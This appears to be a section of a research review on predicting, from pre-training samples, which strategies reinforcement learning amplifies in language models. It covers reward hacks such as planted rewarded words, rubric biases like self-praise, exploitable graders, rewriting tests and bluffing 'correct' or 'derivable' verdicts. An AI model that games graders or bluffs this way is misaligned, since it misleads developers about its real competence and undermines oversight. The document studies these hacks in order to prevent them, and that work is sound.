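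The researchers also tried expert iteration, a method close to best-of-n selection. They sampled 64 answers per problem, kept the correct ones, fine-tuned the original model on them, and repeated the process with the new model's samples. After three rounds, the model leaned only slightly towards TinyGSM, whereas PPO had made the same starting model use it almost exclusively. Filtering the samples for correct answers therefore identified the right winner but greatly underestimated its share after PPO.

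### Different strategies for different problems

Grade-school problems are similar enough for one format to suit them all. *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) uses a task where the best strategy depends on the problem. The model does arithmetic modulo 11 with relabeled numbers. Evaluation problems give a starting number and a list of operations, and ask for the result. Inversion problems give the result instead and ask for the starting number. Forward reasoning applies the operations in order, while backward reasoning undoes them, starting with the last.

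The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 2,048 worked solutions, choosing one of the two strategies at random for each, and then used GRPO on longer problems. The base-rate rule makes no prediction here because the strategies start equally common. Models fine-tuned on only one strategy give an estimate of each strategy's success rate before RL. On the longer problems, forward reasoning solved 97% of evaluation problems and 11% of inversion problems, and backward reasoning solved 12% and 39%. With equal numbers of each problem type, the average is about 54% for forward reasoning and about 25% for backward reasoning, so the rule that picks the strategy with the higher average reward predicts forward reasoning for both types. Applied to each type separately, the same rule predicts forward reasoning for evaluation and backward reasoning for inversion.

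The separate forecasts were right. Within about 40 steps, the model learned which strategy to use for each problem, and its accuracy eventually rose from 47% to 96%. All three seeds reached at least 95%. When Krishnamurthy and colleagues made evaluation problems 50%, 75% or 90% of the training set, the share of forward reasoning settled at that same percentage.

Measuring entropy over all answers can hide this kind of collapse. In the balanced run, strategy entropy over all answers stayed near 0.69 nats, as expected when two strategies are used equally often. But entropy on any single problem must have fallen close to zero, because the model almost always used the strategy that suited the problem.

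The result also depended on the learning rate. At five times the usual rate, models that could use both strategies ended with 51% to 54% of the maximum reward in three of four settings, compared with 96% to 98% at the usual rate. Models that could use only one strategy also typically ended in the fifties, so at the higher rate, models may have settled on one strategy before learning where the other was useful. This explanation is a guess, because *Select and Improve* doesn't report which strategies the models used at that rate. The starting models were of the same kind in every setting, so no one could have predicted the difference from their samples.

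### Planted words with known base rates

Prime Intellect, which sells hosted training, tested how a hack's base rate affects how quickly a model learns it. The company asked Llama 3.2 1B to write a story about an ancient forest and rewarded stories that contained a particular word that the prompt never mentioned. Each run lasted 100 steps, with 128 answers per step.

| Rewarded word | Share of answers before training | Steps until half of answers contained it |
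|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | Over 100 (47.7% at step 100) |

The prompt had no other requirements to compete with the rewarded word, so both rules forecast the same winner in every row. The table instead tests speed. Under the replicator equation, the log-odds of using a rewarded word rise by the same amount at every step. "Forgotten" and "midnight" fit this well, each rising by about 0.23 per step. At that speed, "ocean" would have taken 24 steps, "copper" 25 and "Tuesday" 28. All three took much longer, probably because training could not reinforce the word until it appeared in a sample. At a base rate of 0.16%, only 18% of batches would contain the word, compared with 87% at 1.56%.

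The base rates for rare words are imprecise. All six base rates are whole multiples of 1/640. If Prime Intellect counted 640 answers, "Tuesday" appeared once, "copper" twice and "ocean" three times. A word that appears once in 640 answers could have a true rate anywhere from below 0.01% to almost 0.9%, so "Tuesday" may not have been the rarest of the three.

Prime Intellect describes one experiment per word and mentions no repeats, so each number of steps seems to come from a single run. It puts the cost of a run at $0.64, so ten runs for each word would have cost about $40 in total. It is plausible that rare words generally take longer, but this did not always hold in the repeated runs of Deng and colleagues.

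In the company's "silver" experiments, the reward combined the writing instructions with the hidden word:

(1 − w) × score on the instructions + w × (1 if the answer contains "silver", otherwise 0)

where w is the weight of the hidden reward. Before training, "silver" hardly ever appeared, so the base-rate rule predicts ordinary answers that follow the instructions. The payoff rule predicts "silver", because adding one word raises the score of almost any answer. "Silver" reached half of the answers in all five versions of the task, so the payoff rule was right each time.

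Prime Intellect attributes the differences in speed to competition between the two parts of the reward, and the way GRPO calculates advantages could produce this effect. Suppose one answer in a group of eight contains "silver" and all eight follow the instructions equally well. Dividing by the group's standard deviation gives that answer an advantage of about 2.6, however small the bonus for the word. If the instruction scores instead have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the word adds 0.1, its average advantage is only about 0.4. A hack therefore gains fastest when all the answers score about the same on the visible task.

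This can make a sensible countermeasure backfire. The company added an instruction not to use the letter "v", which "silver" contains. This reduced the hack's payoff, so under the payoff rule, hacking should have decreased, but the company reports that the hack did better. It attributes this to the new instruction making the visible score harder to improve. In another test, telling the model not to write about metals made the onset earlier, at step 41 instead of step 64. These comparisons also seem to use single runs. Two apparently similar runs without such a message reached half at steps 58 and 64, so differences of a few steps mean little.

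The company also found that the variance of the hidden reward within groups peaked within two steps of the hack's takeoff. For a yes-or-no reward, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the share of answers that earn it, so it is largest at p = 0.5. The company defines takeoff as the point where p passes 0.5, so the peak and the takeoff nearly coincide by definition. "Silver" took about 20 steps to go from almost no answers to half of them, and the variance rose steeply over those steps. A developer could use that rise as a warning during training, but not to forecast the hack before training starts.

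### Equal bonuses for different biases

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) compares different hacks that earn the same bonus. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO, and another language model scored its answers against a list of criteria called a rubric. A second judge added 0.5 whenever an answer showed a planted bias, such as particular words, a reassuring tone, praise for the answer itself or a fixed structure. The researchers planted each bias separately in health questions and in an instruction-following task, which gave eight settings.

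Their definition of onset requires the bonus to have visibly inflated the reward and the bias to appear in a stated share of high-scoring answers, between 15% and 30%. Onset therefore comes earlier than it would if it were defined as the bias appearing in half of all rollouts.

| Task | Planted bias | Odds ratio with task success | Onset (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Reassuring tone | 1.02 | 68 |
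| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Health | Fixed structure | – | None |
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | Fixed structure | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Instructions | Reassuring tone | – | None |

Onset ranged from step 68 to never, although a forecast based only on the bonus would have predicted no difference between the biases. Wang and colleagues explain the timing with the odds ratio, which is above 1 if biased answers are more likely than others to do the task well. Within each task, a higher ratio went with an earlier onset. Each task has three points, which would fall in the predicted order by chance one time in six. Both tasks would do so one time in 36, so the pattern is suggestive but not firm.

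The odds ratio partly measures payoff. A self-praising answer earns the bonus but loses reward if it does the task worse, so the payoff rule should use the whole reward, not just the bonus. But this loss doesn't seem large enough to explain the delay. If 40% of ordinary answers succeed, an odds ratio of 0.53 means that 26% of self-praising answers do, which is a small loss compared with a bonus of 0.5. Differences in base rates probably explain some of the rest. Wang and colleagues attribute the two failures to rarity and expect that much longer runs would have found those hacks too.

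The size of the bonus had a moderate effect, but the type of bias mattered more. Raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 moved the onset from step 133 to step 70 for particular words in the health task, and from step 316 to step 262 for fixed structure in the instruction task.

Samples from the starting model might not give the same odds ratios. Wang and colleagues measured the ratios over the first 60 steps of training, before any hack had become common. Using only the first 30 steps changed the ratio for fixed structure from 0.86, a slight disadvantage, to 1.01, which is no disadvantage.

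### Hacks that did not take hold

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, tried to produce reward hacking and largely failed. It built about 750 programming problems with 26 types of exploitable grader and put a hint about each exploit in the problem description. An exploit passes the flawed grader even when the model can't solve the problem, so if the strategy with the highest reward wins, the models should learn to hack. Across many versions of the training, Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits, which presumably raised the rate of hacking at the start of training. In one run, the gap between the flawed grader's scores and a secure grader's scores grew a fifth as fast as the reward. Part of that gap came from real attempts at a solution that had bugs the weak tests missed.

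Qwen3 models do learn to hack in other settings. In *Steering RL Training* and in the SimHack runs, they quickly learned to exploit a single loophole present in every problem. EleutherAI used 26 types of exploit, with only about 29 problems for each, so reward for one exploit could make the others more likely only if the model learned a general habit of looking for exploits. Fine-tuning experiments suggest that Qwen3 doesn't easily form that habit. After training on 13 types of exploit, Qwen3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of the other 13 when asked to look. Without being asked, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25% of them, while Qwen3 exploited fewer than 5%. A forecaster who pooled all exploits into one class called "hacking" would have overestimated how quickly reward for one exploit could reinforce the others.

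*A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* describes seven failed attempts to produce a hack with GRPO in Wordle, a game in which the player has six turns to guess a hidden word. Green tiles mark correct letters in the right place, and yellow tiles mark correct letters in the wrong place. The model, a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, could already solve more than half of its games. In the sixth attempt, yellow tiles earned more than green ones and rewards added up over turns, so a player who prolonged the game would earn an estimated 3.2 to 3.4 points, compared with 2.0 to 2.1 for a fast solver.

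Six-turn games also earned more than two-turn games in samples from the starting model, averaging about 2.00 points compared with about 1.06. The payoff rule therefore predicts longer games, while the base-rate rule predicts ordinary solving. The author predicted hacking in each of the last four attempts and was wrong every time. The final model in the sixth attempt solved 58% of its games, compared with 60.5% before RL. In the seventh attempt, the author removed the KL penalty, and the solve rate didn't change.

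The sixth attempt did seem to show hacking partway through. Between training groups 60 and 80, the average game length rose to 5.38 and then 6.00 turns, before falling to 3.75 by group 100. The author concludes that the hack appeared but did not last. Chance could also explain the rise. The faithful policy's groups each had eight games with the same hidden word, and the starting model already averaged about five turns per game. If these figures describe single groups from the same kind of setup, one difficult word could raise the average to six turns without any change in strategy.

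The sampled payoffs were also misleading. Most long games in the samples were probably long because the model had not found the word, whereas the hack required it to avoid the word deliberately. The model learned to do this when fine-tuned on a scripted player's games, but a run of 100 groups, or about 800 games, gave it little chance to discover the hack by itself.

Failures like these are probably more common than published results suggest, because researchers who want to study hacking have reason to abandon a setup where it doesn't appear. EleutherAI did this when it moved from Qwen3 to GPT-OSS.

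### When each rule works

In the puzzle experiments of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, which rule was right depended on how common the more successful strategy was in the pretraining games. After a key has failed twice, switching to the other tool works 57% of the time and trying the key again works about 34% of the time. The payoff rule always predicts the switch, and the base-rate rule predicts the key as long as switching is rare. When the pretraining games included the switch in one of 23 such decisions, the payoff rule was right in nearly all runs with small groups. When they included it in one of 232 or less often, the base-rate rule was right in all 90 runs.

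The payoff rule therefore works only if the better strategy earns reward in enough groups during the run. About 35 groups gave even odds in these puzzles. That number won't apply everywhere, but rough calculations for other experiments give similar magnitudes. In *Steering RL Training*, the hack that took over would have appeared in about 46 groups over 200 steps even if it had never become more common. "Tuesday" would have appeared in at most about 20 groups over its whole run, and it made up almost half of the answers by the end. By the same calculation, with 32 groups of eight per step, test-rewriting with a base rate of 1% would appear in nearly 500 groups over 200 steps. That favors the payoff rule, unless honest solving displaces the hack early.

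The base-rate rule works best when the better strategy is too rare for the planned run to reinforce, or when the strategies have equal payoffs after counting failed attempts, as the theorem of Barzdukas and colleagues suggests.

Both rules work better when applied to each type of problem separately. A forecast based on a single average would have predicted forward reasoning for every problem in *Select and Improve*, and it can miss a hack that earns reward only on problems the model can't solve. Separate forecasts require more samples, because each type of problem gets only a share of them.

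In the billion-parameter model in *Echo Chamber*, plain language won although it began as neither the most common format nor the most accurate, so neither rule would have predicted this result. A correct forecast would have required estimating how much each format could improve during training.

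## Does a strategy's payoff before training hold during training?

Base-model samples let a forecaster measure a strategy's payoff before the model has practised it. Rewriting the tests works every time from the start, so its payoff can't rise. Honest solving can improve with practice, but only while the model keeps sampling it, and entropy collapse may eliminate it before it improves.

A strategy's payoff can change a lot during training. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy and colleagues also trained models that knew only backward reasoning, and RL raised their success on inversion problems from 39% to 96%. When the RL problems were as short as the fine-tuning ones, success on the longer problems fell to 26%. The starting models were the same in both cases, so their samples couldn't have shown how much the strategy would improve. Models that knew both strategies also kept getting better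 at carrying them out long after they had learned which one to use.

In that task, the strategy that was better at the start was also better at the end. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) studied the harder case, in which one strategy always yields the same reward and the other starts out slightly worse but can improve.

### A sure verdict against a checked one

In one of their tasks, a model judges whether a Python function is correct. The model can answer "buggy" and give a counterexample, an input on which the function should fail. A program runs the function and a correct version on that input, and the answer earns r if the results differ and 0 if they match. The model can also answer "correct". Tests can never fully confirm that a function is correct, so the grader gives that answer a reward of b without checking it. If the function is buggy, answering "correct" is a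 bluff that always earns b, while attempting a counterexample earns r with probability p, or pr on average.

Suppose a group of n answers to a buggy program contains k bluffs and n − k attempts. The group's expected mean reward is (k·b + (n − k)·pr)/n. Subtracting this from what each strategy expects to earn gives the expected advantages:

A_bluff = ((n − k)/n) · (b − pr)

A_attempt = (k/n) · (pr − b)

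The value of k affects the size of the advantages but not their sign. In any group that contains both strategies, attempts have a higher advantage than bluffs on average if pr is greater than b, and a lower one if pr is smaller, so the threshold is pr/b = 1. One of the models, a 3-billion-parameter coder, gave a valid counterexample in 73.5% of its attempts before RL (p = 0.735). With b = 0.3, its attempts would have a higher average reward than its bluffs once r exceeded 0.41.

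This is the payoff rule applied to buggy programs alone. It gives the right forecast if p stays where it was before training.

### Why a nearly extinct strategy barely moves

Let h be the probability that the model answers "buggy" on a particular program. Added up over a group of n answers, the expected push towards that verdict is

(n − 1) · h(1 − h) · (payoff gap)

where the payoff gap is pr − b on a buggy program. With groups of eight, the factor in front of the gap is 1.75 at h = 0.5 but only 0.14 at h = 0.02. The main reason is that far fewer groups contain both verdicts, 15% instead of 99%.

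The push also acts on the log-odds of the verdict, and the same change in log-odds moves a probability of 2% much less than one of 50%. For a single program with the same payoff gap, the probability therefore changes about 160 times more slowly at h = 0.02 than at h = 0.5. A strategy that becomes the better one after it has almost disappeared can take a very long time to return, much like the late switch to test-rewriting in the toy model.

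Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, prove a general version. As the probability of one kind of outcome approaches 1, the gradient of the average reward shrinks at least in proportion to the total probability of the other kinds. To train models to give up safely when a task was too hard, they set the reward to 1 for success, c for a safe fallback and 0 for an error. In a version of Minesweeper with c = 0.5, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with a standard policy-gradient method close to GRPO always fell back and never won.

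With the same three payoffs, a different training objective produced a model that won 77.4% of its games. That objective maximizes a weighted sum of the logarithms of the probability of succeeding and the probability of avoiding an error, which gives rare successes much more weight. Playing to win was therefore the better strategy, but training with the first method eliminated it. The same starting model and payoffs led to opposite results under the two objectives. This matters for forecasting bluffs too, although developers want the sure option in moderation, unlike a bluff.

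### Two rewards with the same starting payoff

Most of Bottman and Oblomkov's runs used logic puzzles, whose answers a program can check exactly. In each puzzle, the model gets some facts and if-then rules and must decide whether a particular statement follows from them. It answers "derivable" with a proof, or "underivable" with a list of everything that does follow. A valid proof earns a reward of 1 and a correct list earns r. Answering "derivable" without a valid proof still earns b = 0.6, so the model can bluff by giving that answer on an underivable puzzle.

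The main comparison started from a 3-billion-parameter model whose lists were correct 77% of the time. With r = 0.737, an attempt earned 0.57 on average and a bluff earned 0.60, so pr/b was 0.95. Four runs used the real checker, and another four used a lottery that gave a reward of r to an "underivable" answer with probability 0.77, whatever its list contained. At the start, the strategies had the same base rates, average payoffs and spread of scores under both rewards, so any forecast based only on those quantities must be the same for both.

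After 160 steps, the models trained with the checker gave the honest verdict on 68% to 85% of new underivable puzzles, while those trained with the lottery did so on at most 1%. Neither simple forecasting rule fits both results. The base-rate rule predicts honesty, because the starting model gave the honest verdict on about 99% of these puzzles, but this is wrong for the lottery runs. The payoff rule predicts bluffing, which is wrong for the checker runs.

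The checker raised the payoff of an attempt because it rewarded only correct lists, which taught the model to write more of them. The model's success rate rose to 86% or 87%, which lifted pr/b to about 1.06. The lottery rewarded wrong lists as often as correct ones, so the payoff of an attempt could not rise. Bottman and Oblomkov also checked whether the success rate rose only because the model stopped attempting puzzles it tended to fail. Late in training, attempts succeeded 12 percentage points more often than the starting model's, and about 11 of those points came from doing better on the same puzzles.

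The honest strategy came close to losing even with the checker. In all four checked runs, its share of puzzles fell to a low of between 6% and 48% before recovering. Bottman and Oblomkov describe this as a race between bluffs crowding out attempts and attempts getting better. The two checked runs at pr/b = 0.93 looked alike for the first 30 steps, but by step 100 one had recovered and the other was at 35% after falling to 7%.

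At pr/b = 0.80, every checked run from this model collapsed, and improvement at the task might not have prevented this. Attempts would have needed to succeed 97% of the time to earn more reward than bluffs, about ten percentage points above the rate the model reached in longer runs.

The coder is a clearer example of collapse removing a strategy too early. At pr/b = 0.95, its attempts needed to succeed 77% of the time. When the same model trained at ratios of 1.25 and 2, they came to succeed about 80% of the time, so it could probably have improved enough at 0.95. But at that ratio, the model had stopped choosing the honest verdict for any held-out buggy program by step 20, and it still chose none at step 100. It had too few attempts left to learn from. There was only one run at each ratio, and the model may have reached 80% partly by attempting easier programs.

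### Results in seven conditions

Bottman and Oblomkov tested the threshold on two levels of puzzle difficulty, two code models and a set of school mathematics problems. They also "sharpened" both puzzle models by first training them with a reward given only for valid proofs and lists, which raised p without changing the task. A run survives if the model gives the honest verdict at least 60% of the time at the end, and collapses if it does so at most 20% of the time.

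| Task and starting model | p before RL | Nearest pr/b at which all checked runs collapsed | Nearest pr/b at which all survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier puzzles | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Easier puzzles, sharpened | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Harder puzzles | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| Harder puzzles, sharpened | 0.77 | None found | 1.07 |
| Code, 3B coder | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Code, Phi-3.5-mini | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
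| School mathematics | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

No run with a ratio above 1 collapsed in any condition, which is a strong result for a threshold with no fitted constants. The result isn't very precise, however, because most entries in the last two columns come from one or two runs and the gaps between them are wide. Three code runs at ratios of 1.25 and 1.6 ended between the two outcomes, with honest verdicts on 39% to 58% of buggy programs.

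In the mathematics condition, the sure option was to answer "I don't know". A correct answer earned 1, "I don't know" earned 0 and a wrong answer earned −λ. Adding λ to all three rewards changes no advantages, because the group mean rises by the same amount, so this is the same problem with b = λ and r = 1 + λ. Before training, 70% of the model's answers were correct. When λ was set so that answering had a higher expected reward than "I don't know" only above 75% accuracy (pr/b = 0.94), the model's accuracy passed 75% within 40 steps, and it still answered 94% of problems at the end of training.

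A harsher penalty required 90% accuracy, but two runs reached only 77% and 80% before the model almost stopped answering, between steps 40 and 80. It then said "I don't know" to at least 99% of problems, including every problem it had solved in all eight samples before training.

### How the other training problems affect the threshold

The simple threshold considers only buggy programs, but half of the training programs were correct. On those, "correct" is the right verdict, and rewarding it there also makes it more likely on buggy programs. Bottman and Oblomkov add up the expected pushes from both kinds of program, assuming small updates and replacing the similarity between two programs' gradients with its average for each kind of pair. Under these assumptions, a step makes the honest verdict on buggy programs more likely exactly when

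p̃r/b > 1 + κ, where κ = s · (W_o·c)/(W_t·b)

The first term, p̃, is the success rate of attempts, with each buggy program weighted by h(1 − h), so programs on which the model almost always gives the same verdict get little weight. W_t is the sum of those weights over the buggy programs and W_o is the same sum over the correct ones, so each measures how much the model's verdicts on that class still vary from sample to sample. On correct programs, c is how much more reward the right verdict gets than the wrong one. The last term, s, is how strongly an update on a correct program moves the verdict on a buggy one, relative to an update on another buggy program. It is 0 if the model treats the two classes separately and 1 if it treats them alike.

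For the coder, W_o was 1.04 times W_t, s was 0.89 and c was equal to b, so κ was about 0.92. Its weighted success rate was 0.67, lower than the plain one. With these values, the honest verdict gains from the first step only if pr/b is above about 2.1.

The requirement then loosens, because the model soon settles on the right verdict for correct programs and W_o shrinks. A run with a ratio between 1 and 1 + κ should therefore bluff more at first and later become more honest again. On the easier puzzles, runs at 1.07 and 1.25 fell from 99% honest to between 84% and 94%, then recovered to between 94% and 98%. In the training samples of these runs and one at 1.6, by steps 11 to 18 κ had fallen far enough for honesty to start recovering, but honesty kept falling until steps 29 to 34. Part of the delay comes from the optimizer, which averages each update with earlier ones.

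The dip was much deeper on code. At a ratio of 1.25, the share of buggy programs on which the coder gave an honest verdict fell from 66% to zero by step 30, then rose to 39% by step 100. Anyone extrapolating from the first 30 steps would have forecast permanent bluffing. When Bottman and Oblomkov removed the correct programs from training, which sets κ to zero, the dip disappeared and honest verdicts reached 92% by step 10, but by step 30 the model was calling every correct program buggy.

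The same coupling limits how much a developer can gain by raising r. If the reward for the honest verdict on buggy programs is too high, the model starts to give that verdict on correct ones too. Measurements before RL predicted this ceiling at a pr/b of about 2.15 to 2.2 for both code models. After training at a ratio of 2, the models recognized 79% and 78% of correct programs, about as many as before training. At 3, they recognized 45% and 52%. The prediction held in both models, but with one run per ratio and none between 2 and 3, these results can't place the ceiling precisely.

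### A prediction recorded before the runs

Bottman and Oblomkov also simulated the race. They assumed that the checker raises the success rate in proportion to how many attempts the model makes, up to a limit, and they fitted three constants to runs far enough from the threshold that luck should not matter. In the simulation of the easier puzzles, a checked run had no chance of winning at pr/b = 0.80, a 15% to 59% chance at 0.93, and a near-certain chance at 0.95. The range at 0.93 is wide because two versions of the update rule fitted the earlier runs equally well but produced different results there.

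They then fitted the simulation to other runs on the harder puzzles and recorded a forecast for pr/b = 0.92 before those runs had finished. They predicted that each of three runs with the checker would have a 4% to 13% chance of surviving 160 steps, that all three lottery runs would collapse, and that the checked runs would stay more honest than the lottery runs. The results matched the forecast. The checked runs ended at 20%, 36% and 47% honest, and the lottery runs at 0.2% or less.

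The absence of survivors is weak evidence for the simulation, because the simple threshold also predicts it for any ratio below 1. The simulation also correctly forecast that the two rewards would produce different amounts of bluffing, which is better evidence because their starting payoffs were equal. But by step 40, the checked runs had fallen to between 4% and 15% honest, lower than one version of the simulation allowed for, and the lottery runs collapsed faster than either version predicted.

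By about step 40 in the checked runs, the success rate had risen enough that attempts earned more reward on average than bluffs. But attempts were so rare by then that their frequency had not fully recovered 120 steps later. A developer who stopped at step 160 would have a model that usually bluffs, even though bluffing now earns less reward.

### Paying generously first

If the honest strategy loses because it improves too late, Bottman and Oblomkov suggest training at a high pr/b first, and cutting r only once the success rate p has risen enough to keep pr/b above 1 at the lower r. On the easier puzzles, they trained a model at a ratio of 3 for 100 steps, which raised p from 0.77 to 0.87. They then cut r to the level that had given the original model a ratio of 0.95. The model stayed at least 89% honest for another 100 steps, while the runs that started at the lower r had all fallen below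 50% at some point.

The difference was larger on the harder puzzles, where sharpening served as the generous phase and raised p from 0.66 to 0.77. At r/b = 1.39, all three runs from the sharpened model ended between 78% and 82% honest, while honesty survived in none of the three runs from the original model at the same ratio. But the sharpened model had 200 extra steps of training, so the difference could be due to the extra training rather than the order of the rewards. The three sharpened runs also all started from the same sharpened model.

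The check mattered less than one would expect from the theory. When the generous phase on the easier puzzles used the lottery, the success rate stayed at 0.76. Honesty fell to 29% after the cut but then recovered to 83% within 100 steps, even though the ratio had been only 0.93 at the cut. Starting with almost no bluffs seems to have given the checker enough time to raise the success rate.

The results suggest that forecasters should sample the model again whenever the reward changes. A forecast for the second phase based on the original success rate would have put the sharpened model at 0.92, below the threshold, when it was actually at 1.07.

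### From two known verdicts to ordinary reward hacks

A typical coding grader is less favorable to the honest strategy than these experiments, because it gives rewritten tests the same reward as a real solution. If the hack always works, r and b are equal, so pr/b equals p, which is 0.8 in the coding example. Practice can raise p to at most 1, so honest solving can match the payoff of test-rewriting but not exceed it. Honest solving would have the higher payoff only if the developer gave more reward to solutions that pass a stronger check, or if the hack sometimes failed.

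To estimate the ratio, a forecaster must also have already identified the strategy and be able to sample it often. Bottman and Oblomkov knew both verdicts in advance, and in the two fine-tuned code and puzzle tasks the verdict came at the start of the answer. They measured p for each puzzle model from eight answers to each of 2,000 puzzles. A forecaster with only ten examples of a strategy that succeeds 77% of the time would have a standard error of 13 percentage points. This would make pr/b uncertain by about 17%, which is much wider than the 0.92 to 0.95 band in which the outcome on the easier puzzles depended on luck.

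The threshold also depends on the algorithm. Standard GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the standard deviation, but these runs only subtracted the mean. Dividing gives extra weight to groups in which every attempt succeeds, because their rewards differ only by r − b. Bottman and Oblomkov calculate that this would lower the threshold for the easier puzzles to pr/b = 0.77, but they didn't train a model to check. If they are right, standard GRPO would favor honesty at 0.95 even if the success rate didn't improve.

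The models had 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters and trained for at most 200 steps in a single phase, so the exact ratios probably won't carry over to larger models or longer runs. Whether training initially favors or discourages a strategy may be a more general guide. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared ways of spot-checking answers for reward hacks during GRPO in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*. For each run, they used samples from the starting model to calculate whether the average update would favor or discourage hacks. This correctly predicted whether the run would suppress hacking in 33 of 39 cases, including 13 of the 16 in which they had recorded the prediction in advance.

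Hacks already made up about a quarter of the answers when those runs began, and the runs lasted only 40 steps, so the push had little time to change. Its size also predicted poorly which method would work best. Forecasts of this kind may soon become inaccurate. Bottman and Oblomkov cite a study of controlled edits to a reward model in which the predicted ranking held for the first 30 steps but had reversed by step 200.

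## Do base-model samples contain the strategy that wins?

A forecaster can estimate a base rate only for a strategy that appears in the base model's samples. The winning strategy may be common in those samples, as Alice was in the Gemma experiment, or so rare that the samples miss it. Or the base model may produce the parts of the strategy but almost never combine them, so the complete strategy appears only after training has made the parts more common.

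*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) proposes two measurements to tell these situations apart before training: how often the model produces a complete solution, and how often it can carry out each step when given that step separately. If both are high, RL can amplify the solutions the model already produces. If the model can carry out the steps but rarely produces a complete solution, the result depends on whether training happens to sample one. Some of the small models in Qu's experiments executed every step reliably but didn't improve under RL because they never sampled a complete solution. After a modest amount of fine-tuning on complete solutions, RL produced large gains.

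A model can also earn reward on a task while failing tests of the skills the task seems to need. Qu takes this as a reason to check whether the list of skills is right and whether the model has memorized the answers or found a shortcut. A forecaster who sees this pattern should look for a reward hack.

### How many samples it takes to see a rare hack

If a strategy has base rate p, the chance that n independent samples contain it at least once is

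1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The hack that took over in *Steering RL Training* had a base rate of 0.09%. A forecaster who drew 1,000 answers would have a 59% chance of seeing it at least once, and would need about 3,300 answers for a 95% chance. A run of 50,000 rollouts, roughly the size of that experiment, would contain the hack about 45 times even if training never made it more common.

Finding no hack in 1,000 samples is therefore weak evidence of safety. The hack's base rate could still be as high as 0.3% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval), in which case it would appear 150 times in the run. A set of 1,000 samples would miss a hack with a base rate of 0.07% half the time. That hack would appear 35 times in the run, about the number that gave even odds of learning in the puzzles of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues.

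Training also searches further than sampling does, because each rewarded hack makes the next one more likely. The forecaster's samples all come from the same distribution. Reinforcement is how even rare words could spread in Prime Intellect's story experiments, and why the company concludes that no base rate is low enough to rule out a hack.

Entropy collapse, however, reduces how often the run samples rare strategies. If the 0.09% hack became ten times rarer after the first 50 batches of 256 answers, it would appear about 15 times in the run instead of 45, which is still far more than the 0.9 appearances expected in the forecaster's samples.

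The chance of seeing the hack also depends on how the forecaster spreads the samples over prompts. Suppose the model hacks 9% of the time on ten prompts out of 1,000 and never on the rest, which also averages 0.09%. Sampling one answer to each prompt would reveal the hack about 61% of the time. Sampling fifty answers to each of 20 randomly chosen prompts, also 1,000 in total, would reveal it only about 18% of the time, because the 20 prompts usually include none of the ten.

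A forecaster can close the gap by taking more samples, such as the million that Deng and colleagues drew for SimHack. Nobody can read that many answers, so the forecaster needs an automatic way to recognize a hack. Grading the answers with both the planned grader and a stricter one will find those that pass only the planned grader, even if nobody knows in advance what the hack is.

### How often RL solves problems that the base model cannot

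For ordinary problem-solving, very large samples from the base model usually contain a solution. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared RL-trained models with their starting models on the same questions, drawing between 256 and 16,384 answers per question and counting a question as solved if at least one answer passed.

| Trained model | Solved by both | Solved only before RL | Solved only after RL |
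|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL v2, 1.5 billion parameters | 2,388 | 175 | 48 |
| Skywork-OR1, 7 billion | 2,685 | 86 | 26 |
| Nemotron, 14 billion | 2,418 | 23 | 8 |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion | 761 | 104 | 83 |

Chance affects these counts, because a model can miss a question that it solves only once in 10,000 attempts. But chance alone would produce about as many gains as losses, and the split here is 175 to 48. RL mostly made solutions easier to reach. On hard graph-colouring puzzles, it raised the share solved in one attempt from 12% to 96%, but the starting model also solved every puzzle when given 2,048 attempts.

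The losses tended to build up during training. In one run that Wu and colleagues followed, by step 30 the model could solve 13 olympiad questions that it couldn't solve at the start, but had lost the ability to solve 22 others. By step 300 it had gained 5 and lost 61. On two other tests, the model could solve more questions partway through than at the start, but fewer by the end. A strategy can therefore become available during a run and then disappear. Fine-tuning another model on worked solutions preserved or increased the number of solvable questions on all six tests, while RL on the same problems reduced it on four, so the training problems alone don't explain the losses.

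These results are another example of token entropy moving in the opposite direction to answer diversity. ProRL's average token entropy rose from 0.44 to 0.52 nats, while the entropy of its final answers fell from 1.30 to 0.66 nats, equivalent to a drop from 3.7 equally common answers to 1.9. Answer entropy includes wrong answers, so part of its fall comes from accuracy rising from 54.5% to 65.4%. Neither entropy measures the variety of strategies, since two methods can give the same answer.

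More recent work also found that RL rarely enables a model to solve problems outside the base model's reach. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released RL models with the models they started from. Problems that only the trained model solved in eight attempts, minus those that only the starting model solved, contributed at most 2.1 percentage points to the change in accuracy on any of four test sets. Yang then checked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved. Most of these wins disappeared when the starting model had more attempts or the trained model had to repeat its success. In others, the two models' answers differed only in form, which left five wins that passed these checks.

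Yang also compared the trained and starting models' solutions to problems that both could solve. For 28 problems, a language model identified the step that separated the trained model's correct solution from the starting model's incorrect one. It judged 26 of these steps decisive, and all 26 appeared in other samples from the starting model. Often the starting model had written the step but failed to carry it through.

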